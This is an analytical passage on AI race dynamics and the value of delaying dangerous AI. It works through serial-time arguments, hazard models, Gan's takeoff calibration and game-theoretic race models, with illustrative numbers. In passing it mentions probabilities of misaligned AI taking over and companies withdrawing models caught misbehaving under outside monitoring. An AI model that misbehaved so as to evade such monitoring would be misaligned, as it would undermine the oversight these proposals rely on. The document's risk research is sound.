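To estimate how much risk it adds by bringing dangerous AI closer, a developer needs to know how many months it takes off the arrival date and how much risk each lost month adds. Gan calculated the risk per month from a model of the last stage of AI development. He got about 6 percent of the total hazard, the rate assumed earlier for the invented company. But this result depends heavily on other people's rough judgements, and with different ones an extra month of delay makes catastrophe more likely.

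### Research that hiring cannot speed up

Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, makes the best-known argument for treating time as precious. Soares thinks most work that advances both capabilities and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) does more harm than good, although some researchers defend it on the grounds that it helps alignment more. In Soares's view, the work does harm because it uses up serial time, the calendar time needed by research whose steps must follow one another, which adding people doesn't shorten.

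In his toy example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. A staff of 180 working in parallel could do 900 of those in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, is 26 years away, all four projects can finish. If someone's research shortens that to 24 years, none of them can, even if the same research completes the other 900 person-years.

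Soares thinks theoretical work is the most serial, especially finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. In the worst case, a new generation has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can complete it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a discussion thread about his argument, repeats two of his historical examples, Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Research on how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

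In the toy example, the value of a month depends on how much time the 25-year projects have to spare. Bringing AGI forward by six months does no harm because the projects still finish in time, but bringing it forward by another year is fatal because they no longer do. If AGI were only five years away, an extra month would make no difference, since the projects would fail either way.

Nobody knows how long the serial work will take, so the value of a month of delay changes less abruptly than it would if the length were known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work is equally likely to need any number of months from 1 to 120, and that finishing in time lowers the probability of catastrophe by 50 percentage points. Each month of delay then has a 1 in 120 chance of being the one that lets the work finish in time, so it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.4 points. Soares explains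 why lost time may be impossible to make up, but he gives no probabilities for estimating how much risk a lost month adds.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

A commenter on Soares's post suggests that AI could do some of this work. Imperfect alignment methods might be good enough for the next generation of AI, which could then help develop methods for the generation after it. The methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, so the commenter expects this to work only if progress is slow enough, and thinks it would probably require developers to agree not to build AI they can't align.

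AI systems might not remove the need for serial time, though. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that research can be limited by a shortage of workers or by the difficulty of dividing and coordinating their work. The shortage of workers has usually been the tighter limit, but coordination may matter much more if AI supplies a vast number of them. A million AI researchers could be little better than a thousand at a problem whose steps must be done in order, unless they also finish each step faster.

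The same limit could slow capability research, which would give alignment more time. So Soares's argument is strongest if alignment needs long chains of reasoning but AGI mainly needs bigger versions of existing systems. If AGI also depends on a long chain of discoveries, only research that shortens that chain brings AGI much closer.

If better models do make alignment research more productive, the months just before the most dangerous systems arrive could be worth more than months today. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes this argument. The group cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance.

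### State hazard and step hazard

A delay also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing capabilities. State hazard is the danger per month of having a capability, and step hazard is the danger per unit of advance. A laboratory that stores a deadly virus faces state hazard, because the chance of a leak grows with every month of storage. Creating a new strain with unknown properties carries step hazard, regardless of how long the laboratory keeps it.

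Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that under pure state hazard, faster progress cannot increase the total danger. They write δ(A) for the hazard per month at technology level A. Instead of adding the hazard up month by month, they add it up level by level:

H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress, so dividing by it gives the time spent at each level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world takes ten months to pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard of 0.02 a month, which adds 0.20 to cumulative hazard. At twice the speed, the danger may rise sooner, but the stage lasts five months and adds only 0.10. If the technology never becomes safe enough for H to be finite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary burst of speed does not change that.

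With step hazard, the value of a month of delay depends on how danger varies with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the monthly hazard proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard but halves the number of months, so the total hazard stays the same. If ζ is 2, the monthly hazard quadruples and the total doubles. They compare this case to running experiments at the same time when it would be safer to run them one after another.

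Speed can also raise the total hazard, H, if protection improves with time instead of with technology. In one of their examples, the hazard at time t is the technology level multiplied by a protection factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, H is 2 and the probability of catastrophe is 86 percent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This resembles Soares's worry, because protection doesn't speed up when technology does and so can fall behind.

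Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless conclude that acceleration would probably lower cumulative risk or leave it unchanged if policy is optimal. In their model, a richer society gives up more consumption for safety, and the prospect of faster growth makes survival more valuable. A developer can't rely on this conclusion without showing that governments would respond this way, and soon enough.

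### Gan's takeoff model

Gan combines safety research with both kinds of hazard. He models a takeoff period that starts when AI can fully automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. It advances according to

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is computing power and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. Computing power doubles every six months. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed. The factor φ(F) represents AI helping with AI research, and at the end of the period it makes research ten times as fast for the same computing power. Progress therefore accelerates sharply. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, but capability reaches its halfway point only after about 15.

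Safety knowledge, S, grows according to

dS/dt = σ × y

where σ is the amount that safety researchers learn per month at their normal share of computing power (5 percent), and y adjusts for larger or smaller shares. Gan sets σ at 0.086. Half the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half rises with the square root of the share.

The hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

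The term h(F) is the state hazard, which accrues every month spent at capability F. The next term is the step hazard per unit of advance, k(F), multiplied by the speed of advance. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. A year of normal safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The value of a month is then

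V = H′(x) ÷ τ(x)

where H′(x) is the hazard added by a small increase in the research share, and τ(x) is the number of months that increase saves. At full speed x is 50 percent. Raising it to 51 percent brings the end of the period forward by 0.11 months and adds about 0.009 to H. Dividing 0.009 by 0.11 gives a V of about 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month.

The 8.3 percent is the net of two effects. An extra month of safety learning removes 10.8 percent, and an extra month of exposure to dangerous models adds 2.6 percent. These figures don't net to exactly 8.3 because of rounding.

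### The value as a share of total risk

Gan's 8.3 percent applies when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. If that probability is 25 percent, V falls to 1.7 percent a month. The table converts both figures, and two smaller cases that Gan also reports, from cumulative hazard into percentage points of probability.

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Cumulative hazard, H | Value of a month, V | V as a share of H | Fall in probability per month of delay |
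|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 8.3% | 6% | 2.1 points |
| 25% | 0.288 | 1.7% | 6% | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.63% | 6% | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.31% | 6% | 0.3 points |

V is about five times larger in the first row than in the second, but the effect in percentage points is less than twice as large, because a given amount of hazard changes the probability less when the total hazard is already high.

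The 6 percent stays steady across the four rows because Gan keeps the effectiveness of safety research proportional to the hazard, so V rises and falls with H. The rows are therefore not independent estimates, and if that effectiveness is wrong, all four are wrong.

A commenter on Soares's post has an intuition that implies a far lower value per month. He thinks each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future's value. If that time were 18 months, like Gan's takeoff, doubling it would add 18 months, each worth only 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points on average. Gan's figures for the 75 and 25 percent cases, which also aren't based on data, are more than twenty times as high.

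### Where the inputs come from

The table lists the main inputs behind the 8.3 percent.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| Probability under strict safety regulation | 40% | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| Split between state and step hazard | Half each | Assumption by Gan |
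| Share of hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters | Assumption by Gan |
| Learning per month, σ | 0.086 | Gan's fit to the 40% |

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in less than a week and gave these figures "for the sake of example". It said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Its assumption of three frontier companies doesn't affect V. Gan calls all his numbers illustrative. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, also gives 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The 25 percent comes from Samotsvety, a forecasting group that estimated the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent.

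The 40 percent figure matters most, because Gan uses it to estimate how much researchers learn in a month. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulators cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent by making companies stay below a risk limit that outside assessors enforce. Companies could meet the limit by slowing down, choosing safer designs, paying for expensive monitoring or withdrawing a model they catch misbehaving. Gan assumes, as he acknowledges, that the whole improvement comes from a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power stands still and safety research continues as normal. If the other measures account for part of the improvement, a month is worth less than he calculates.

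This error could be large. If the pause alone would cut the probability only to 60 percent, Gan's fitting equation gives a σ of about 0.037, less than half his value.

V also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. With the 75 percent held fixed, V is about 4.6 percent a month for a 9-month takeoff (3.3 percent of total hazard) and 10.4 percent for a 36-month takeoff (7.5 percent of total hazard). A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in less time, so each extra month brings more exposure.

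### Early months and late months

V measures a small slowdown spread over the whole takeoff, so it can't settle whether late months are worth more than early ones. For that, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates the value of a short pause at a particular date. It equals the knowledge gained per month multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff the calculation is

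0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

An early month is therefore worth 0.117 of cumulative hazard, about 8 percent of the total. With the lower σ of 0.037, it is worth about 0.05.

The value of a month's delay falls as the takeoff proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9. By then, a pause prolongs exposure to a very dangerous model, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, a month's delay at the start is worth 0.255 and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, the value turns negative at month 14.8.

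This contradicts the AI Futures Project's view that time late in the takeoff is worth more, but only because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. He also tests other assumptions, using a 12-month pause with extra safety research. If productivity triples over the takeoff, the best time to start the pause is still the beginning. If half the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best start moves to month 2.1, with almost no benefit from waiting. If both happen, the best start moves to month 9.2. A pause starting then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the beginning. So the AI Futures Project could be right if stronger models help safety research a great deal and early research becomes obsolete quickly, but even then waiting adds only about 3 points in this example.

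A delay before the takeoff is most like a pause at the start of it, because the models are still relatively safe and nearly all the hazard is still to come. The delay could be worth less than 0.117 a month if today's models give alignment researchers less help or if what the researchers learn doesn't carry over.

### When an extra month adds danger

V is negative whenever the added exposure outweighs the added learning. If safety research produces no knowledge, for example, each extra month only prolongs the exposure, and Gan finds that V is negative at every research share.

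He gives an example in his paper on deadlines. A regulator cuts the share of computing power for capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the extra year raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

V can also be negative even when safety research works. Suppose there is no step hazard and state hazard is the same at every capability level until the takeoff ends. Each month is less dangerous than the last as safety knowledge grows, but the hazard never quite reaches zero. Ending the takeoff a month later therefore adds a month of danger and removes none. Delay can help only if some of the danger comes from later models or from building them, because the extra knowledge can reduce that danger.

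More productive safety research doesn't always make a month of delay more valuable, either. In Gan's model, V first rises with σ and then falls, because very productive researchers leave little hazard for another month to remove. At the full-speed research share, the σ Gan uses is already close to the value at which V peaks.

### Stored-up jumps

Delay can also fail because the inputs to AI keep growing in the meantime. If companies stop training new models for a year but keep buying chips, they can go faster when they start again. Researchers call this a compute overhang. Withholding a method could have a similar effect, because a rival that discovers it later could use it with far more computing power than the first developer had.

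In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months, because computing power quadruples during the pause. The pause can reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing. It adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, because the early AI models are fairly safe, but spending less time at the more dangerous levels afterwards removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the probability rises, because the AI models in use during the pause are too dangerous.

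This result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed, the case in which ζ is 1. If hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up quickly could be more dangerous than never having paused. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that chips left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

Catching up also affects how many months of acceleration to attribute to a developer. In Gan's model, V is the value of a month of delay at the end of the takeoff, when most of the danger occurs. If computing power grows regardless of what the developer does, a developer that brings the start of the takeoff forward by a year may bring the end forward by only about five months. Multiplying V by twelve instead of five would then more than double the estimate.

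## Race models: how one developer changes what rivals do

A developer that makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner may also change how careful its rivals are. Economists study this race effect with models in which each competitor chooses between speed and safety, knowing that the others face the same choice. Three such models give different results when one competitor leaves or slows down, partly because they differ in whether competitors can watch one another and react.

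### A race that one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

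A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε. Each extra win is worth s, so the team gains s × ε. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the probability of disaster rises by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 1/2. Both teams settle there, because neither can do better by changing alone, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent.

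For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), capped at 1. With three teams, safety falls to 1/3 and the probability of disaster rises to 67 percent.

If one of three teams leaves, the risk falls by 17 percentage points, even though someone still builds the AI, as the replaceability claim assumes. This drop is entirely a race effect. The model has no arrival dates, so there is no acceleration effect, and the teams are equally careful, so there is no safety margin effect.

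A team could also stay in the race and slow down. Armstrong and colleagues don't work through this case, but we can calculate it from their payoffs. Suppose one of the two teams irrevocably commits to full safety. If its rival kept its safety level s at 1/2, the rival would win 87.5 percent of the time and the risk would fall only to 44 percent. But with that advantage, the rival has less reason to take risks. Its best choice is now an s of about 0.82, which still wins two races in three, and the risk falls to 12 percent. The cautious team wins less often, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because it never causes a disaster when it wins.

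### More teams and more information

The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, so skill matters more than in the first example.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

Information raises the risk here because it shows teams when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have a chance. When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how much safety it can maintain without losing, so a close race is the most dangerous.

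Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when each knows both teams' capabilities.

Removing a team lowers the risk in every row of the table, but it can raise the risk when skill matters much more than in those rows. With µ = 6, an enmity of 1 and private knowledge, going from three teams to two raises the risk from 3.1 to 3.7 percent. In this case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one. A developer would need to know how much rivals gain by skimping on safety before assuming that its exit would lower the risk.

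### Sharing out a departing firm's resources

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's capability disappears when the team does. The replaceability claim usually assumes instead that rivals take over the missing developer's staff, computing power and investors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn examine this possibility in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) by holding the industry's total resources fixed.

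Each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share devoted to speed and raises the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if someone reaches AGI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms have 40 units of resources each, and each spends 26 on speed and 14 on safety. One closes and the other two split its resources equally, so each now has 60. With one fewer competitor to beat, each spends 36 on speed and 24 on safety. The industry still has 120 units, but its total spending on speed has fallen from 78 to 72, and whichever firm wins will have spent 24 units on safety instead of 14.

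So risk can change even if rivals inherit everything a developer had. Conversely, if a group of researchers leaves an existing company to found a more careful one and the total pool doesn't grow, the split itself pushes the industry to move faster. The new company would have to be careful enough to offset that.

### Racing for something with negative value

A firm can keep racing to AGI even when reaching it has a negative expected payoff for that firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the expected payoff turns from positive to negative above a critical market size, because competition has made the conditional risk so high.

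Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm 20. If the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent, reaching AGI first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A firm would get 0 if nobody built it, so it would prefer that. But if a rival builds it with the same risk, the firm gets −8. It races because −2 is better than −8. Dziuda explains in an article from her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

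*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It treats investment in AGI as an option that a firm can exercise now or later. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money, and making the shared catastrophe more severe doesn't deter them.

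These results support the developers who say they would like to stop but can't do so alone. They also imply that even a selfish firm has a reason to want a limit on everyone, because it would no longer have to sacrifice safety to keep up.

When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on conditional risk depends on the number of firms. Conditional risk falls if there are fewer firms than the critical market size, because each can spend more on safety as well as on capabilities, and rises if there are more. So when a departing firm's resources pass to its rivals, they may make the remaining firms safer or more dangerous, depending on how many are left. If total resources are fixed, having fewer firms lowers conditional risk overall.

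If one firm only slows down, its rivals' reaction depends on whether they believe it will keep its word. UChicago Harris reports that in the model, if one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. But Holden Karnofsky predicted that if Anthropic paused, some of its close rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. Both could be right, because a pause that a company can end whenever it likes is a weak commitment.

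The same logic can justify adding a competitor. A government project built to put safety ahead of speed could make private firms more cautious. A private developer claiming the same benefit would need to convince rivals that it won't speed up when they catch up.

### Firms that can change speed at any time

Firms in those two race models decide once how fast to go. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed continuously, so each can respond to what the other has done.

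A firm's speed is anything from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the hazard can grow with the distance. This is a state hazard, so even if the firms pause, it lasts until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and they care about no other harm from it.

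Before a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The constant α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

They compare two patterns of behavior:

- Under racing, both firms go at full speed whatever happens.
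- Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race to a certain distance above the threshold, but then stops until its rival or the threshold catches up. Once level with each other at the threshold, both move at speed g and face no danger.

Whether each of these can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may be rising. The table gives the cutoffs, with numbers for an illustrative case where α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

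| Effective hazard | Illustrative range | Can racing last? | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the outcome when both firms race with the outcome when both pace. Racing raises each firm's speed by 1 − g, and each extra unit of capability adds α − β to its profit after subtracting the effect of its rival's progress. Below the cutoff, each firm gains more from the extra growth than it loses from the danger.

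The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If the firm slows down, it gives up the full α per unit of its own capability, because its rival's progress still hurts it. The hazard must therefore be greater for a firm to hold back alone than for both firms to prefer holding back together.

### Whether a rival will press ahead

The warning that a rival will press ahead is correct when the hazard is low, because neither firm wants to stay at the safe speed forever. It is wrong as a general rule when the hazard is high. Even if a rival always raced, the leader would gain by moving at the safe speed for a short while, so it can't be an equilibrium for both firms to race under all circumstances.

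Between the cutoffs, the warning can be self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. If the firms start level at the threshold, both would rather pace, because the formulas give each firm 0.400 from permanent pacing and 0.345 from permanent racing.

Suppose one firm starts slightly ahead and slows to the safe speed while the other catches up. If the rival then keeps to the safe speed too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival will race forever, the leader gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. In that case, slowing is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so it races. The technology and the danger are the same in both cases, and the leader's choice depends only on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

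In this middle region, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race. Each paces as long as the other always has, and once either races, both race forever. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because racing then offers less advantage over developing at the safe speed. Fudenberg and Koh treat the rate of safety progress, g, as fixed, but a developer whose published safety research raised g would give its rivals a reason to slow down, a race effect in the developer's favor. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

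Firms that start far above the threshold race even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would expose them to too much danger and mean losing too much growth.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, a firm does at least as well by racing as by going slower whenever its rival's path is fixed. They don't study what happens if one firm closes, but this reasoning applies because a closed rival's path is fixed. So if the effective hazard is between the cutoffs and two firms are restraining each other, closing one could lead the other to race. This is the opposite of the usual result in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where fewer teams generally means less danger, and it depends heavily on the assumption that firms care only about profit. A firm that also counted the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

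### Secrecy when rivals can respond

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see each other's progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed capabilities. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but can't catch up.

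Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can last at any lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. In between, with the hazard always below the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the same illustrative parameters, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time, compared with only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that secrecy weakens restraint more when firms have less to fear from a disaster.

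Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal progress before deployment. A developer that lets such evaluators in makes it easier for rivals to trust that it is limiting its pace, while secrecy makes that harder. A developer can therefore affect the race without changing its own speed.

Their conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually adds danger. The difference is that teams in the older model choose only once, so they can use what they learn to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but they can't punish a rival for speeding up. Information helps when firms can react to it in time, which may not be possible at the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but causes instability in the final "breakout"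 stage.

### The missing response rates

Estimating a real company's race effect with any of these models requires knowing how its rivals respond, such as how much OpenAI and Google DeepMind would change their spending on capabilities if Anthropic cut its own by a tenth. None of the three papers measures this. They derive the response from assumed payoffs, and even Gan, who calibrates his model to a specific takeoff, calculates incentives instead of observing reactions.

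The missing number, the size of the rival's response, can matter more than the developer's own restraint. In the two-team example, one team's commitment to full safety cut the risk by 38 points, and 32 of those came from the rival's response. If the rival had taken less care instead, that could have cancelled some or all of the 6-point reduction from the first team's own restraint.

Companies act on the hazard they believe in, so the true hazard is also not enough to predict what they will do. A chief executive who thinks disaster is very unlikely may race even if the true hazard is well above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff.

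The pauses of 2026 provide some evidence of how rivals respond, but a short pause is hard to interpret. A trailing rival that keeps going at full speed while the leader waits could be racing or pacing, because a firm that is behind does the same thing in either case until it catches up.

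## A calibrated model of one developer's restraint

Gan models a race among three companies and calculates how rivals respond when one holds back, which the other race models don't specify. In his illustrative calibration, if one company almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Gan derives the rivals' response from assumptions about the companies' payoffs, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

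### The prize and the payoff

Gan gives each company its own computing power and runs each through the takeoff described earlier. Each company chooses a fixed share of that power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capability research brings forward the company's arrival date, T, when its takeoff ends.

One company wins a commercial prize. Company n wins it with probability

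pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all companies)

Economists call this a logit contest. The constant κ measures how much an early arrival helps. If κ is zero, arrival dates don't affect who wins the prize, and if κ is very large, the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

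Each company tries to maximize

Uₙ = e^(−H) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + B)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, since a catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them. H is the industry's cumulative hazard, and each of the three companies contributes a third of it if they move at the same speed. The second factor discounts later arrival at r = 0.25 percent a month. In the third, Π is the prize and B is the value a company keeps even if it loses. Gan sets Π at three times B. The formula leaves out harm to anyone outside the companies.

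### The racing hurdle

Suppose one of three companies tied in the race considers arriving a month earlier. Its payoff rises by 0.25 percent because it discounts less, and better odds of winning the prize add κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of companies and π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake, which is one half. With Gan's numbers, the better odds add 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or 2.5 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

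On the other side is the added hazard. If all three companies arrived a month earlier, cumulative hazard would rise by V, the value of a month. One company alone adds V/3. It therefore keeps speeding up until V/3 reaches 2.75 percent, or V reaches 8.25 percent. The general formula is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it is worth at least that much. Under a common rule, all the companies arrive together, so no company's odds change and they jointly count all the hazard. Their hurdle is then only r. The racing wedge is the difference between the two hurdles.

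| Part of the racing hurdle | Formula | Illustrative value, percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard the company doesn't count | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

The total, which Gan rounds to 8.3 percent, is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research and finds that a month is worth 8.3 percent at that speed. Gan then sets κ so that the prize accounts for the 7.5 percent that discounting and uncounted hazard don't explain. In this calibration, a company that raced because its managers thought the danger was small would look like one chasing a large prize.

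### How much of the risk comes from the prize

Gan's common rule sets the research share that maximizes the companies' joint payoff. At a full-speed risk of 75 percent, this share is 0.06 percent. The takeoff then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the risk falls to 6 percent. Racing therefore adds 69 percentage points to the risk.

If Gan first removes the contest for the prize but still lets each company ignore two thirds of the hazard it adds, research falls to 0.33 percent and the risk to 12 percent. Removing the contest then closes 63 points of the 69-point gap in risk, or 91 percent. If he first makes each company count all the hazard from its own research, research falls to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

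| Illustrative result | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap the contest explains if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| Part it explains if he removes uncounted hazard first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Neither force alone supports much research. In the lower-risk case, uncounted hazard accounts for more than half of the gap on average.

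Gan finds that both forces would also disappear if every company published all its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would shift the arrival date and hazard for the whole industry, so the companies would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish their findings late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### One company slows down

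If the replaceability claim is right, restraint by one company changes almost nothing. Gan tests something close to this by fixing one company's research share and letting the other two choose their best response. The results below are illustrative and start from a risk of 75 percent.

| Research share of the company that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit |
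|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Gan concludes, correctly, that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But the company is one of three, and its restraint achieves more than a quarter of the rule's benefit. Measured in cumulative hazard, which doesn't flatten out at high risk, its share in the last row is about 41 percent. Its restraint also lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, while the replaceability claim implies no reduction.

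About 14 points of the 18-point fall in risk come from the danger the company's own systems no longer create, and about 4 come from the rivals' response. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent research, the risk would be 61 percent under Gan's formulas. In the two-team example based on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, most of the benefit came from the rival's response. Gan's rivals cut their research by almost a third, but they arrive only about two months later because research speed rises only with the square root of computing power.

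The risk falls less in the lower-risk case, where full-speed risk is 25 percent. If rivals didn't react, one company's move to the coordinated pace would cut the risk to about 18.5 percent.

With B set to 1, restraint lowers the company's payoff from 0.48 to 0.38, even though everyone is more likely to survive. The company arrives about four years after its rivals, so its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 percent. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, to about 1.02, so a company that cares only about its own payoff would wait for someone else to slow down.

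The test leaves out much of what people mean by replacement. It ties a third of the industry's hazard to the work of the company that slows, so that hazard shrinks when the work slows. If the company's customers moved to its two rivals and the hazard moved with them, the risk would fall by less.

### Why rivals might speed up instead

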